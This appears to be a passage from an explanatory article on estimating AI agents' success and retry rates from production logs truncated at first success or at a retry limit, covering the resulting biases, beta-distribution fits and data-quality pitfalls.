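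Production logs usually end at the first success or at a retry limit, which biases simpler estimates of the success rate. If an agent has a 50% chance on every attempt and stops when it succeeds, averaging each task's share of successful attempts gives 69%. Pooling all attempts gives too low an estimate when tasks differ in difficulty, because hard tasks contribute more attempts. For example, if success rates across tasks follow a Beta(0.9, 0.1) distribution and each task is limited to five attempts, 80% of logged attempts succeed, although the average success rate is 90%.

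The product formula works for both kinds of log if the logs include every task. A task solved on the third attempt has u = 1 and v = 2, and one that reaches a limit of five has u = 0 and v = 5. Leaving out the unsolved tasks would overstate how well retries work. In the same example, the first retry would appear to succeed 60% of the time instead of 45%.

A retry limit also prevents an operator from seeing whether later attempts would have succeeded. According to *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026), the observed counts generally can't determine success over a larger number of attempts without assumptions about the distribution. The operator can get some direct evidence by letting a small random sample of tasks continue past the limit.

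In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) used five attempts per question to predict two scores over 60 attempts. Plugging in the raw success rates gave average errors of 13 to 15 percentage points, compared with 1 to 7 for a fitted beta distribution or a mix of several beta distributions. The smallest errors came from a set of 3,600 questions. With 30 questions, the 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide, so a short log isn't enough to set a precise stopping rule.

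The attempts in the log must also resemble the retries the operator plans to make. If the system retried only after timeouts, for example, its recovery rate is a poor guide to how often retries will fix failed tests. Server errors can also distort the estimate. Yang cites a survey by the monitoring company Datadog in which 5% of model calls returned errors. If the log counts such errors as failed attempts, the agent will appear to recover from its own mistakes more often than it does. It is therefore better to fit α and β separately for each type of error, and again after a change of model or prompt.
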